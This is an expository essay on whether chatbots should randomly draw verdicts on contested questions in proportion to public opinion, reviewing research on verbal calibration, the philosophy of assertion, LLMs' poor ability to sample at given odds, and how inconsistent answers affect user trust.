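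Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions. Without instructions, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Choosing the best of several simple prompts for each set of questions raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. Prompts that described the model as good at sensing its own confidence and gave examples of hedged language raised one model's score to 0.75 on questions about people and works, many of them obscure. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, put leading models at 0.5 to 0.7 and describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording doesn't depend on its confidence.

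That description fits a model that always sounds certain, but other models that ignore their own confidence can score higher. If every reply has the same decisiveness d, and confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average score is

1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2

which is 0.5 at d = 1 but 0.75 at d = 0.5. A model that added "it could go either way" to everything would equal the best result that prompting achieved, although its wording would tell the reader nothing about which answers to doubt. Yona and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper about a similar trap: a model that claims 60% confidence in every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated and still cannot separate its good answers from its bad ones. A moderate score should therefore be read alongside the correlation between wording and confidence, which Liu and colleagues found to be weak in most of their models.

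Reasoning models still have this problem. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of roughly 0.64 to 0.78, but it uses a modified version of the metric, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Prompts that had helped other models made almost no difference. One comparison involved a small Llama model that other researchers had trained on examples of reasoning. It used much more hesitant language than the original model (a decisiveness of 0.46, against 0.80, on graduate-level science questions), although one measure of its internal confidence was slightly higher.

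Gani and colleagues also found that a model's measured confidence depends on the method used. Decisive wording correlated at 0.63 with a measure based on token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with one based on repeated sampling. The results differ so much for the same text that we shouldn't assume a model's sampling frequency is its real degree of belief.

A model can use the same hedge, such as "I think", at quite different levels of confidence in different settings. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models. For each hedge, they calculated the average consistency of the sentences in which a model used it, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence elsewhere. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 on new questions from the same task and 0.26 on other tasks. This variation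 is a good reason to have a model write "60%" instead of "probably".

### A confident yes, six times in ten

Suppose a model answers the nuclear question with an unhedged yes in 60% of its replies and an unhedged no in the rest. Both answers sound certain, but about 40% of repeated answers will contradict a yes, so the model's confidence is 0.6 in a yes and 0.4 in a no.

| Reply | Decisiveness | Confidence | Faithfulness |
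|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", drawn at 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "No", drawn at 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "Yes, I'm about 60% sure", drawn at 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| "Yes", given every time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "About 60% of adults would say yes", given every time | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average over the two unhedged draws is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A model that always answers yes gets full marks, so the measure has little to do with fairness or truth. Yona and colleagues in 2026 interpret "I am confident" as meaning that the model would probably give the same answer again. By that standard, an unhedged sampled verdict misleads the reader about what the next reply would be. But they set contested claims aside, and the 2024 study used only questions with a single correct answer, so nobody designed the measure for questions like nuclear policy.

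In the row with the hedged yes, "I'm about 60% sure" earns a perfect score because the number matches the frequency. But a reader will suppose that the model weighed the arguments and came down slightly in favour, when the developer took the number from a poll. Yona, Geva and Matias argue that a single confidence figure is not enough, because a model may be unsure for different reasons, such as an ambiguous question, a gap in its knowledge or doubt about how it ought to behave. The 60% reflects none of these kinds of doubt, only how other people answered a poll.

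Minority verdicts are even harder to hedge. If a model draws "no" 40% of the time, a hedge matching that frequency would be "No, and I'm about 40% sure of that." Anyone who received this reply would ask why the model gave the answer to which it assigned a lower probability.

### Whether "yes" asserts a belief

The hedged no resembles a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed in 1942. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts something presents herself as believing it, so the first half of the sentence conflicts with the second. If a chatbot's "Yes, the country should build them" is an assertion, it presents the chatbot as believing this. When the reply is a random draw, no such belief produced it, and the next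 user may get a no that presents the same chatbot as believing the opposite.

A defender of sampled verdicts could reply that chatbots do not assert anything. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) reports that many philosophers who have written on the question think chatbots do make assertions. But it also quotes Bernard Williams, who in 1973 tied assertion to a speaker's decision to say something that may or may not reflect what the speaker believes. If a language model can neither decide nor believe, its replies are at most "quasi-assertions". The paper points out that this label alone does not make them an inhuman form of communication. That seems right for a user who wants advice. She relies on the reply because it has the form of a judgement, whether or not it counts as an assertion.

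*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) sorts theories of assertion into four families, which define it by its norms, its effects, its causes or the commitments that come with it. A sampled verdict is a problem under each of them. If the norm is to assert only what one believes, a verdict drawn without regard to belief doesn't follow it. If assertion is defined by its effects, a drawn yes has the same effect as a sincere one, because the user thinks that the adviser favours nuclear power. A theory based on causes might not count the drawn yes as an assertion, because a random number produced it, but the user would then mistake it for one. And if an assertion commits the speaker to defending it, the company has committed itself to defending both sides.

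*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao et al., 2026) tested whether language models distinguish between asserting a sentence and merely uttering it. Twelve models were given 200 statements in Moore's form, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." In one version, a woman called Robin sincerely made the statement. In another, a teacher asked her to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment of her own, so only the second half expressed her view. The models accepted the statement more often in the reading version, by 53 percentage points when they reasoned first and by 40 when they did not. For ordinary sentences, the increases were only 6 and 15 points.

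When the models had to choose what to say in various situations, they asserted what they would believe there, even against the evidence. So the models treat an ordinary statement as a sign of belief, and a verdict drawn at random without disclosure goes against that convention. The result is weaker evidence that the models understand the convention. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recalled a rule about Moore's paradox instead of working out what the speaker must believe, and two of the model families mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning.

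### Labelling the draw

A possible remedy is to begin the reply with "One view drawn at random from the American public". The words that follow then report somebody's opinion, just as the first half of Robin's sentence reports what is on the worksheet. The model sincerely asserts only that it made the draw and got this result. Because it doesn't present "yes" as its own belief, it doesn't contradict itself if it tells the next user "no". OpenAI's sample reply with the imaginary coin is honest for much the same reason.

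The label has to be accurate. If a developer has removed some opinions or given some groups extra weight, "drawn at random from the American public" is false, and the label should disclose the change. The label also has to cover any argument that accompanies the sampled view. If that argument includes a claim that new reactors take fifteen years to build, a reader cannot tell whether the figure is presented as fact or only as something supporters or opponents tend to say. A careful reply would separate the sampled opinion from the claims it presents as fact. Even then, a user might copy the verdict into an email without the label.

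A sampled answer can be honestly labeled and still leave the reader poorly informed. If the model writes "One view drawn at random: yes," the reader won't mistake the answer for the model's belief, but the share of people who agree could still be anywhere from about 16% to 99%. Adding the odds would tell the reader more: "About 60% of American adults would answer yes and 40% no. One view drawn at random from them: yes." But once the reader knows how opinion divides, the final yes adds nothing. Anyone who wants to leave the decision to chance can use the same odds without the model's help.

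A labelled draw is more useful when the reader wants to hear one person's point of view. A teacher might ask for a randomly chosen citizen's opinion on nuclear power, with that person's reasons, to start a class debate. The label describes exactly what the teacher asked for, and the class won't mistake the answer for advice.

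## Whether current models can make such draws

To split its replies 60/40 in line with public opinion, a model has to know how opinion divides, or get the figures from a poll, and then pick answers at those odds. It has to do this while handling each request separately, with no record of what other users heard. Language models are moderately good at stating how opinion divides, but most fail at picking answers in the same proportions.

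### Two hundred calls, one answer

Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the more likely of two options every time they asked for odds of 70 to 30. They also tested other odds, making 200 separate calls for each at temperature 1.

| Odds requested | What GPT-4o returned |
|---|---|
| A 70%, B 30% | A 100% |
| A 50%, B 30%, C 20% | A 98%, B 2%, C 1% (rounded) |
| 1 or 5 with equal chances, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 in every call |
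| Five options at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% | The likeliest option in every call |
| 1 to 5 with equal chances | The same number in 94% of calls |
| Always 5 | 5 in every call |

In the third row, the model never gave a 2, 3 or 4, as instructed, but it ignored the rest of the instruction. When the researchers swapped the odds so that B had 70%, it switched to B in all 200 calls. So GPT-4o took the odds into account, but it treated them as evidence for a single right answer.

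It did little better when given no odds to follow. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when the researchers ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%. Telling the model to think of a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number is below 0.7 and B otherwise, does not fix this. GPT-4o applied the rule correctly in every call, but its numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

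Such a complete failure might have been specific to GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. It helps to see what goes wrong inside the model before turning to newer ones.

### Why a higher temperature does not repair it

Researchers call the scores from which a model computes its probabilities logits, and the difference between the two highest is the logit gap. With two options, the temperature formula reduces to

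P(A) / P(B) = exp(gap / T)

A 70/30 split means odds of 2.33 to 1, so gap / T has to equal ln(2.33), or about 0.85. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 in GPT-4o. With that gap, the odds in favour of A are about 2.5 million to one at temperature 1 and about 1,600 to one at temperature 2, the highest setting OpenAI allowed. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but at that setting thousands of irrelevant tokens would compete with A and B, and the reply would probably be gibberish.

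The gap was 6.5 without any mention of odds, and telling the model to give B 30% of the time more than doubled it.

Temperature also can't change the order of the options. If a model gives "no" a higher probability than "yes" on a question where 60% of the public says yes, raising the temperature moves its answers towards 50/50 but never past it. Researchers who can read a model's probabilities can rescale them afterwards at whatever temperature works best. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared models' answers with surveys of several social groups. Rescaling cut GPT-4's average total variation distance from 0.55 to 0.27, but Llama 3's only from 0.50 to 0.47.

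### The part that post-training plays

Jang and colleagues also compared three small models with their versions from before post-training. On five sets of odds, the average distance from the target rose after post-training from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. The earlier versions were poor samplers too, but they did spread their answers. An occasional good score can be luck, since the post-trained Llama came within 0.02 of a 70/30 split but gave the same side about nine times in ten when asked to toss a fair coin.

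OLMo-2's distance grew at every stage of post-training, which can be measured because its developer released a copy of the model from each stage. The distance was 0.24 before post-training, 0.32 after training on example conversations, 0.41 after training on pairs of better and worse replies, and 0.44 after a last stage that rewards answers a program can check. The earlier calculation, in which RLHF turns a 60/40 split among raters into a 98% chance of a yes, can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's distance more than doubled after post-training that reportedly involved only imitation of example answers and no RLHF.

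The earlier versions had three worked examples in their prompts and the post-trained ones had none, which could have made the comparison unfair. To test this, the researchers kept the prompt the same and varied how much of post-training's change to the model's parameters they applied. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.20 with none of the change, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125% of it. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, but not to follow instructions, scored 0.17, so extra training alone did not increase the distance. These models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Repeating the experiment on a leading model would require its earlier version, which companies rarely release.

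### Newer models

Jang and colleagues repeated the sampling test on five other model families, including some released in late 2025 and 2026. The table shows how far each model's draws were from the requested odds. The last column shows each model's worst result on any of five tasks when it wrote a list of 20 draws in a single reply.

| Model | One draw per call, 70/30 | One draw per call, fair coin | List of 20 in one reply |
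|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.475 | 0.050 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.130 | 0.195 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.295 | 0.055 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.300 | 0.455 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.140 | 0.269 | 0.015 |

A model that always gives the likelier option scores 0.3 in the 70/30 column, and a model that always gives the same side of the coin scores 0.5 in the next column. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both. GPT-5.4 did better than most, though its "fair" coin landed on one side about 70% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash's coin was nearly fair, but at 70/30 it chose the likelier option almost every time, so a model that can match one set of odds may not match another.

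*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, had similar results. It gave models 448 tasks, such as drawing a number from a named statistical distribution, predicting the output of a program that uses random numbers, or shuffling a short list. It put each task to a model 100 times in separate calls and used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the answers could have come from the correct distribution. Every model passed fewer than 40% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5%, while a Qwen model with only 2 billion parameters passed nearly 18%. Models did somewhat better when allowed to reason first.

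The pass mark was generous. On a yes-or-no question, the test statistic is the difference between the two shares of yes answers, and by the usual approximation a model would fail only if that difference exceeded about 0.22. A model that answered yes 75% of the time when the right figure was 60% would nearly always pass. But most of the tasks are harder than choosing between two options at stated odds, and none concerns public opinion. The benchmark is therefore more useful as evidence that the weakness is general than as a forecast of how a model would handle the nuclear question.

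The models produced the near-perfect lists in the last column of the table even though they failed when they made one draw at a time. Jang and colleagues found that the order of the items was almost identical from one GPT-4o list to the next. For the coin, the model mostly alternated heads and tails. It was composing a list with the right proportions, which is closer to describing a distribution than to drawing from it. When they asked for a "list" of one item, the model went back to giving the most likely answer.

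Asking a model for many draws in one reply doesn't always work either. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for 1,000 draws from each of 15 statistical distributions, then tested whether the draws matched the distribution. When the models wrote all 1,000 in one reply, the median model passed 7% of the tests. When each draw was a separate request, as it would be for a chatbot serving separate users, 10 of the 11 models passed none.

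### Stating the shares instead

The list results suggest that a model may have learned a distribution that it can't draw from. Meister and colleagues call this a knowledge-to-simulation gap, and *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) describes the same pattern as a knowing-doing gap. For contested questions, it matters whether the model has also learned what the public thinks.

Jang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on 100 questions from Pew surveys, each with a five-point scale of answers. They first used the common method for simulating a survey, which was to give the model a one-sentence description of a person (race, sex, age, education, income and party), ask it to answer as that person, and pool the answers of 100 such personas. The pooled answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from Pew's results. When they instead asked the model, without personas and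 in one call per question, what percentage of the public would choose each answer, the distance fell to 0.22.

Personas copied from Pew's actual respondents did no better, at 0.48, so poorly chosen personas didn't cause the gap. It arose because each persona's answers barely varied. When the researchers put 20 of the questions to five personas 50 times each, 57 of the 100 persona-question pairs produced the same answer every time. Drawing answers was also less accurate than describing the results where the model's knowledge was weak. On the 25 questions whose results GPT-4o described worst, its descriptions were off by 0.34 and its pooled persona answers by 0.49.

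Meister and colleagues had found much the same with older models and several ways of asking. GPT-4's stated percentages were 0.23 away from the survey results on average, and sequences of 30 answers written in one reply were 0.28 away. The probabilities from which the software would draw a single answer were 0.55 away, which is worse than the 0.36 from spreading the answers equally over all the options without reading the question. In 2025, Jiayi Zhang and colleagues turned stated percentages into Verbalized Sampling, a general technique for getting more varied output from models. On the 100 Pew questions, it performed about as well as Jang and colleagues' version, at 0.23.

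The advantage holds for newer models. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 descriptions of real respondents to an American survey and to one covering 63 countries, and asked it for either a single answer or a probability for each option. They compared the resulting distributions of answers with the real ones by Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. Asking for probabilities cut the divergence from 0.082 to 0.017 on the American questions and from 0.274 to 0.037 on the international ones.

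A distance of 0.22 is still large, and it may understate the model's error on unfamiliar questions, because pollsters publish their results and the training data could include some of them. Jang and colleagues warn that descriptions may be less accurate for populations that the training text covers poorly, and that nobody can check them in advance where there is no survey.

Chen and colleagues' results also count against pairing each user with one survey respondent, since the model would have to predict that person's answer to any question not in the survey. On the international questions, all four models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at predicting individuals' answers than a simple table of how people with the same background usually answer. The models also exaggerated how far identity determines opinion, so a user paired with a conservative respondent would mostly get stereotypically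 conservative answers. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

### Training a model on survey results

If post-training causes much of the failure, different training might reverse it. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 1,506 questions from Pew surveys, keeping back 15% of them for the final test. Ordinary training would reward one correct letter for each multiple-choice question. Jo instead gave the model the share of people who had chosen each letter and penalised it by the cross-entropy loss. For a question that splits 60/40, with q for the model's probability of a yes, the loss is

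−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

At q = 0.98 the loss is 1.58, because the model gives almost no chance to an answer that 40% of people chose. At q = 0.5 it is 0.693, and at q = 0.6 it reaches its minimum of 0.673. Training nudges the model's parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, so on each question the probabilities move towards the survey shares. (The expression is the one that proportional draws maximise in the bargaining argument, with the sign reversed.)

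On the questions it had not seen, the model's average distance from the survey results fell from 0.22 to 0.13. These are Wasserstein distances, so they are not comparable with Jang and colleagues' figures. Using a single temperature for all questions reduced the distance only to 0.17. Using a separate temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but choosing those temperatures requires the survey results the model is supposed to predict. The training also carried over between subjects, and a model trained on questions about politics came closer to the public's answers about trust in institutions.

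Training on surveys lowered the model's score on a standard exam of general knowledge. Jo suggests this may be because the exam also uses lettered options. A second model, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, scored better on the exam but became worse at writing. It cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without a punchline.

The most important result for a chatbot, which Jo mentions only briefly, is that the survey-trained model's replies showed no clear difference from the original's when users asked questions in their own words, such as what it thought of the death penalty or universal healthcare. The training had changed which letter the model picked on a form and apparently little else. To get proportional verdicts in conversation, a developer would have to train on whole replies, sorted by verdict, which nobody in this group of studies has done.

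The method's results also depend heavily on the model. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison with an earlier system that trains on survey shares in a similar way. That system gave the best results of any method when used with Mistral, a small model, but when used with Qwen2.5 it did worse than asking the untrained model.

### Estimating opinion where no poll exists

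Wu and colleagues' own method estimates the shares without any survey answers. Given a question and a country, a language model selects which characteristics matter besides age and gender, such as religion or education. The system combines these characteristics into groups, uses public statistics to estimate how common each group is, and removes implausible combinations. For each group, the model generates a typical person and then several points of view that such people might hold. A model then gives the probability of each answer from each point of view, and the system averages these probabilities within groups and then across them.

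On nearly 29,000 question-country pairs, this method reduced the error by 13% to 25% compared with Modular Pluralism, an older method that combines several models trained on the writings of different communities. The newer method needs no new training and can produce estimates for questions no pollster has asked.

The estimates are still rough. Their average error, measured as a Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence), was between 0.27 and 0.29. For comparison, mistaking a 60/40 split for 90/10 gives a distance of 0.25 or 0.30, depending on the base of the logarithm. The system did slightly better when every group counted equally than when larger groups counted for more, although a real population's opinion depends on how many people are in each group. Wu and colleagues report that the error was greater for the larger groups, which partly explains the result. The method's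 accuracy therefore doesn't come from reconstructing the population faithfully, and a developer who claimed to give every citizen equal weight could not honestly use the more accurate version, which weights groups equally.

### Leaving the draw to ordinary software

Ordinary software can make the draw instead of the language model, since computers have long been able to pick at given odds. For the nuclear question, the system would look up the poll and find 60% for yes. The software would generate a random number between 0 and 1 and choose yes if it was below 0.6. The system would then instruct the model to write a reply that supports the chosen verdict. The model would only have to follow an instruction to give one particular answer, which even GPT-4o did without a mistake when told always to answer 5.

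Jang and colleagues tried a version of this. GPT-4o wrote down the requested odds, and a standard program made 200 draws from them. The result was within 0.01 of a 70/30 split. Abaskohi and colleagues cite related work showing that leading models can draw at the right odds when given a random number from outside, but not unaided.

Software can't correct a mistaken share, however. If a model estimates that 80% of the public wants more nuclear plants when the figure is 60%, the software will still answer yes to 80% of users. The system could be very accurate if the share came from a good poll. Otherwise, its answers will reflect the errors of 0.2 or more that models make when they describe opinion.

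Making the draw in software also weakens the case for drawing at all, because the system already has the shares of opinion before it writes its answer and could show them to the user with almost no extra effort. A developer therefore can't defend sampled verdicts as a way to convey opinion that the system is unable to state.

Researchers who simulate surveys sometimes need a separate answer from each imagined person. Jang and colleagues suggest that they use software to shuffle the order of the options and vary the phrasing from call to call, which reduced the distance between the model's answers and Pew's results from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only the spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. In a chatbot, the same method would make the answer a user gets depend on wording, which defenders of stable answers already object to.

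### How much answers vary already

Current chatbots do not always give the same answer when asked the same question. According to Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, Mesut Cicek and colleagues took 719 hypotheses from business research papers and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each was true or false. They used the free versions, ChatGPT-3.5 in 2024 and ChatGPT-5 mini in 2025, both now dated. For several hypotheses, the ten answers split evenly. The university reports 73% consistency, but does not make clear whether ChatGPT gave ten identical answers to 73% of the hypotheses or ten correct ones. If it means correct ones, the share with identical answers must have been higher, since a model can also be wrong ten times in a row.

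Even on the less favorable reading, ChatGPT's answers were far steadier than a proportional draw would be. A model that answered yes at 60/40 odds would give the same answer all ten times on only about 0.6% of questions. The variation was also biased, because ChatGPT labelled just 16.4% of the false hypotheses as false. The study used questions with answers in the research literature, so it doesn't measure how often a chatbot reverses itself on a contested question such as nuclear power.

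People aren't perfectly consistent either. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who were given the same personality item twice gave the same answer about 73% of the time. This matches the ChatGPT figure only by coincidence, since it counts pairs of answers about oneself, while the ChatGPT figure counts sets of ten answers about research findings. Nine models playing the same people repeated their answers between 54% and 99% of the time, and seven of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were more consistent than the humans.

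A public that splits 60/40 consists mostly of people who lean one way and usually stay there. Drawing a fresh answer for every reply would make one adviser vary as much as the whole population, so the human figure doesn't justify the practice, even though it shows that people waver too. If the aim is to resemble people, the software should simulate the same respondent each time a user asks and only occasionally change that respondent's answer.

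The variation in models' answers today therefore gives users neither a stable position nor a rough sample of public opinion. It is usually too small to represent a divided public, and nothing keeps the odds of each answer close to the share of people who hold that view. On one immigration question in Chidichimo and colleagues' tests, the human respondents used all eleven points of the scale. GPT-5.6 Sol, answering on behalf of the same kinds of people, used only the points from 6 to 10, so anyone on the lower half of the scale had no chance of hearing their own view, however many times they asked.

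## How people respond to answers that vary

A chatbot that drew its answers from public opinion would contradict itself far more often than current ones do, and its users might trust it less. That would be bad only if the chatbot had been reliable, because people are better off when they stop believing an unreliable adviser.

### Trust, reliance and warranted reliance

Trust is the confidence people say they have in an assistant, for instance when they rate its competence from 1 to 7. Reliance is how much they follow its answers, which researchers often measure as the share of questions on which a person's final answer matches the assistant's. Warranted reliance means following the assistant when it is right. The three can vary independently. People may say they distrust a chatbot and still copy its answers, or follow it as often when it is wrong as when it is right.

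Suppose an assistant answers yes-or-no factual questions and is right with probability a. People follow it with probability f, whether or not it is right, and otherwise give the opposite answer. The share of questions they get right is

a × f + (1 − a) × (1 − f)

Now suppose they see the assistant contradict itself, and f falls from 95% to 70%.

| How often the assistant is right | People's accuracy when they follow 95% of answers | When they follow 70% |
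|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 32% | 42% |

The same fall in reliance costs users 20 percentage points with a good assistant and gains them 10 with a bad one.

A user who ignores a chatbot's randomly drawn answer to a contested question loses almost nothing, because there is no right answer to follow. But the same chatbot also answers questions about medicines and tax forms. A user who sees it reverse itself on nuclear power may start to doubt those answers too, which is harmful if most of them are right.

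### Several answers side by side

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested how people respond to seeing a model's replies vary. They recruited 19 people at their university, nearly all graduate students, and gave each of them one question with replies from GPT-4. Every participant saw a single reply, a set of ten, and another set of ten with similar passages highlighted in matching colours. The questionnaires showed no significant effect on trust, workload or how human the model seemed. With only 19 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

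The interviews explain more than the questionnaires. One participant, who saw GPT-4 give ten contradictory replies to a logic puzzle, said a single reply would have been easier to trust because there would have been nothing to compare it with. Another, whose question was whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, said they wouldn't need to check the main answer on Google if it never changed. Repeating an answer can therefore lead people to trust a model even if the answer is wrong.

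Swoopes and colleagues report that people who had asked for advice on balancing work and life were more welcoming of disagreement. This is weak support for drawn answers, because only four people were in that group and the replies they read mostly shared one recommendation, to set boundaries. None of them had to choose between a yes and a no. One of the four liked having several replies because there would always be something in them to approve of. If many people read that way, varied answers would mostly confirm what they already thought.

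In a larger experiment, *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants answered, read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant, and answered again. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others wrongly named Germany. People who read conflicting passages rated the assistant's ability about 0.16 standard deviations lower. They also scored about 0.13 standard deviations higher on questions about what they had read, after adjustment for the number of correct passages. Several said the conflict had made them stop and think. The benefit appeared with two passages but not with three, when some people went with the majority.

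Lee and colleagues also counted how many people switched from their first answer to the assistant's. The following results combine their figures for everyone whose first answer differed from the assistant's.

| The assistant's answer | Switched after one passage, or several that agreed | Switched after three passages that disagreed two to one |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36 of 38 (95%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
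| Wrong | 18 of 19 (95%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Disagreement made people more willing to keep their own answer, but they resisted the correct majority about as often as the wrong one. The groups were small, and the result comes from one factual question. Still, it matches the assumption in the earlier calculation, where people benefit from relying less on the assistant only if it is usually wrong.

People also did worse on the main question when the first passage they read was wrong. Users of a chatbot that draws its answers at random would see conflicting answers one at a time, perhaps weeks apart, so the first may influence them even more.

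### Contradictions inside one reply

People can also notice when a single reply contradicts itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 American adults each answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. Three of the assistant's 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to be inconsistent. In one, it claimed that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with a wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it was not.

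About seven in ten people still followed a wrong answer whose explanation contradicted it. The others were right to be suspicious, since none of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction. Two opposite verdicts on nuclear power are not a sign of error in either reply, because the difference comes from the random draw.

Links to sources did more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Among replies without an explanation, adding links raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%. A developer who worries that users believe a chatbot too readily would therefore do better to add sources than to let its answers vary.

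The contradictions in Theta's replies arose by accident and only in wrong answers, so Kim and colleagues could not tell how contradictions would affect belief in a correct answer. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up with 604 people in August 2025, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, and put contradictions into both correct and wrong replies. Agreement with Theta fell from 85% for consistent replies to 62% for inconsistent ones. People did not clearly follow correct replies more than wrong ones, and the analysis did not test whether contradictions reduced agreement more when Theta was wrong.

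Some participants had first watched a short video that presented language models as machines. They followed only 57% of the inconsistent replies, although they followed consistent ones about as often as everyone else. So what people have heard about a system affects how they respond when it contradicts itself. If a company explained in advance that its chatbot draws answers from the spread of public opinion, users might take a contradiction more calmly, or they might look for contradictions and trust the chatbot less.

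People's reported trust can also fall when the quality of their work does not. In *User Perceptions of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), 31 graduate students worked through verbal reasoning problems with a chatbot that a person secretly operated. Its replies changed in style from one problem to the next, and some were long, unstructured or ambiguous. Students who noticed more inconsistency reported more damage to their trust, with a rank correlation of 0.62 (1 would be a perfect match). Trust did not correlate with how many problems they got right, though a study this small could have missed a weak link. The study also varied only the style of the replies, whereas drawing answers from the spread of public opinion would vary the position they take.

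### When users see only one reply

Participants in these experiments could see the inconsistency on the screen, but a chatbot user who gets a single drawn verdict cannot.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied whether people can tell how reliable an AI assistant is from conversation alone. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each. In the first experiment, with 123 undergraduates, the researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. They showed participants the correct answer after each conversation, but did not do so in the second experiment. Two more experiments compared the assistant with one-line hints and with human advisers.

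| | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been right | Persuaded by one that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

People learned which of the two assistants to believe only when they got feedback; otherwise, they relied on both about equally. Their reliance tended to start high and to fall only when they had evidence of mistakes.

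Users never get that kind of feedback on a contested question, so they can't learn from experience how much weight a randomly drawn answer deserves. If the developer keeps the draw secret, users will probably lose little trust in the chatbot, but only because they don't know the answer was picked at random.

Jones and colleagues also found that conversations with a language model were much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer, and more persuasive than conversations with other people. In the comparison with human advisers, participants went along with the model 83% of the time and with the person 65%. A chatbot that drew a "no" at random and then defended it for five minutes might therefore sway more people than one that only said "no".

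Advice on a moral question can evidently sway people even when the adviser would have told someone else the opposite. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl published an experiment showing this in 2023, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. People may still hold their political and moral views more firmly than a guess about physics.

### What people think of deciding by coin toss

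People may react differently when they know that a decision was deliberately left to chance. A judge in Wayne County, Michigan, flipped a coin to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas, and the state's supreme court publicly reprimanded him for damaging trust in the judiciary. A judge in New York City used a coin to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail. His critics objected to how he had chosen the sentence, without claiming that it was wrong, and he was censured.

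*Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) recounts both cases and reports ten experiments on this reaction, mostly with students in the Netherlands. In the first, a woman of 69 and a man of 32 arrive at a hospital after a car crash that was his fault, and only one intensive care bed is free. One doctor would save the woman because she did nothing wrong, another would save the man because he has longer to live, and a third thinks the arguments are equally strong. Of the 61 students asked about the arguments, 59% agreed with the third doctor. A separate group of 58 had to say what the hospital should do, and only 17% chose a coin toss.

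A second experiment asked other students about fairness. 76% judged the arguments equally fair, but only 36% thought tossing a coin was the fairest way to decide. Both figures were higher than in the first experiment, and the gap between them hardly changed. So fewer people than philosophers might expect accept the argument that a lottery respects equal claims, at least when the lottery is a coin toss and a life depends on it.

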